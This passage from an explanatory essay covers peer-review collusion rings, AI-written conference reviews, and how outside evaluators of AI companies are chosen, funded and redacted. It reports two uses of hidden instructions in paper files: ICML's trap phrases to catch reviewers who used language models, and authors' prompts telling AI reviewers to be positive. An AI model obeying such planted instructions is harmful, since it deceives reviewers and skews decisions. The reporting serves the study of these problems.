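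All these data predate 2026 and mostly concern writing, the task that AI speeds up most, so they are a poor guide to how often people use AI when the task is to state a probability. Copied probabilities are also harder to detect than copied text. Zhang and colleagues point out that detection software relies on the style of a text, and a multiple-choice label has no style. The same is true of an error flag of 10%. The software company could instead check whether a reviewer's flags are wrong on the same changes that a popular AI assistant is known to misjudge.

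### Collusion rings and AI-written reviews

Computer science conferences decide which papers to publish by asking a few researchers to review each one. The reviewers are mostly unpaid, and nobody scores their reviews against a later verdict. Many have also submitted papers to the same conference, so they can exchange favourable reviews.

In *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (2021), the computer scientist Michael Littman described groups of researchers who colluded in peer review. Members told one another the titles of their papers, which were supposed to be anonymous to reviewers. They hid their connections, asked to review each other's papers and gave them high scores. Littman didn't name the people or conferences involved. His account shows how such a ring works, but not how common rings are.

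Collusion rings are hard to detect from the papers reviewers ask to review. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024), Jecmen, Shah and colleagues added simulated colluders to realistic data on these requests. In one dataset, colluders could get assigned to up to 30% of one another's papers without any of the tested methods detecting them.

Jecmen and others had earlier proposed randomizing the assignment, as the Gujarat reform did. Using data from a 2018 machine learning conference, they limited every reviewer's chance of getting any particular paper to 50%. The resulting assignments matched reviewers' expertise to papers more than 90% as well as the best possible assignment. This suggests that a company could make collusion less reliable without giving up much expertise, though a ring that succeeds half the time may still be worth joining.

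Organisers can document reviewers' use of AI more easily if they set a trap. ICML, a large machine learning conference, reported in March 2026 that it had caught about 500 reviewers using language models after they had agreed not to. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers' files telling language models to include certain phrases in their reviews. If the phrases appeared in a review, someone had almost certainly given the paper to an AI. The conference rejected nearly 500 papers connected with these reviewers. The true number of reviewers who broke the agreement was probably higher, because the trap can't catch those who remove the phrases or paste in only part of a paper.

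In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to be positive. A human reviewer who trusted the AI's opinion would be influenced by the author without knowing it. The finding shows that authors tried to get better reviews this way, but not that it changed any decision.

Other figures come from software that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially changed 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews at several AI conferences held after ChatGPT appeared. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which is consistent with reviewers using AI to save effort. In November 2025, the detection company Pangram Labs estimated that 21% of about 75,800 reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference were written entirely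 by AI.

These two results don't show a trend, because one counts text and the other counts whole reviews. Detection errors matter more when accusing a person than when estimating a total. If the software wrongly marked 1% of human-written reviews, about 600 of the roughly 15,900 marked reviews would be false alarms. The estimate would barely change, but a conference that punished every marked reviewer would punish hundreds of innocent people.

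AI help may also make reviews more generous. Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), ran detection software on reviews for ICLR 2024 and compared similar papers. Borderline papers were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if the software had marked one of their reviews as AI-assisted. The comparison wasn't randomised, and without an independent verdict on each paper, it can't show whether the generous reviews were wrong.

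### Outside evaluators of AI companies

Companies that build the most advanced AI have begun to bring in outside evaluators to judge whole models and safety practices rather than single outputs. Here, too, the evaluators' independence depends partly on who chooses them, who pays them and who controls what they publish.

METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has one of the better-documented arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic chose METR but doesn't fund it. METR relies mainly on donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. However,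 it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

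This resembles the Gujarat reform in that METR's income doesn't come from the company it judges. But an evaluator also needs access, which the company controls. An evaluator that expected to lose access after a harsh report would have an outside stake even if the company paid it nothing. Nothing published shows that this has affected METR's findings, and METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

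Readers can do little to check such judgements. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader scope than the categories announced in October. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed this and listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

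A British House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the report. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined to supply the unredacted version and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The missing evidence may well be sensitive, but without it outsiders cannot run the kind of independent check that the engineering colleges ran in Gujarat.

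Risk reports can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

Employee-like access could also reduce the company's influence over what an evaluator sees. METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report relied partly on internal documents and written answers supplied by Anthropic, and on interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on this private evidence. Evaluators who can use internal tools and talk to staff can more easily find evidence that the company didn't think to share or preferred not to share.

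Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to the old system in Gujarat, because Anthropic chose Accenture and will fund its work directly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. These ties are conflicts of interest, but there is no evidence that they have led Accenture to slant a finding. Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better, and Gujarat's central pool provided such funding. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

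In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had chosen Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A month earlier, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that, according to two people familiar with the talks, both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets.

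One proposal was to bar evaluators from working inside more than one company at a time. This would protect secrets, but it could also make an evaluator more dependent on a single company. It would also rule out informative comparisons like the one in Gujarat, where the same audit firms worked under two sets of incentives.

On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The White House set the deadline, which puts voluntary commitments from September into practice. If each company hires its own auditor, the new system will start with the arrangement that the Gujarat reform removed.

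None of these evaluators appears to be paid by a scoring rule, and their findings would be hard to score as worded. "Plausible" could mean a 20% chance or a 60% chance, and no later event would show it was wrong. Instead, one team could state the probability that a second team, with the same access but without seeing the first team's answer, would conclude that a model had crossed the threshold. A funder independent of the company could randomly choose some of these judgements for the second team to repeat, and pay the first team by the Brier score. The two teams might still share blind spots or rely on the same misleading evidence from the company.
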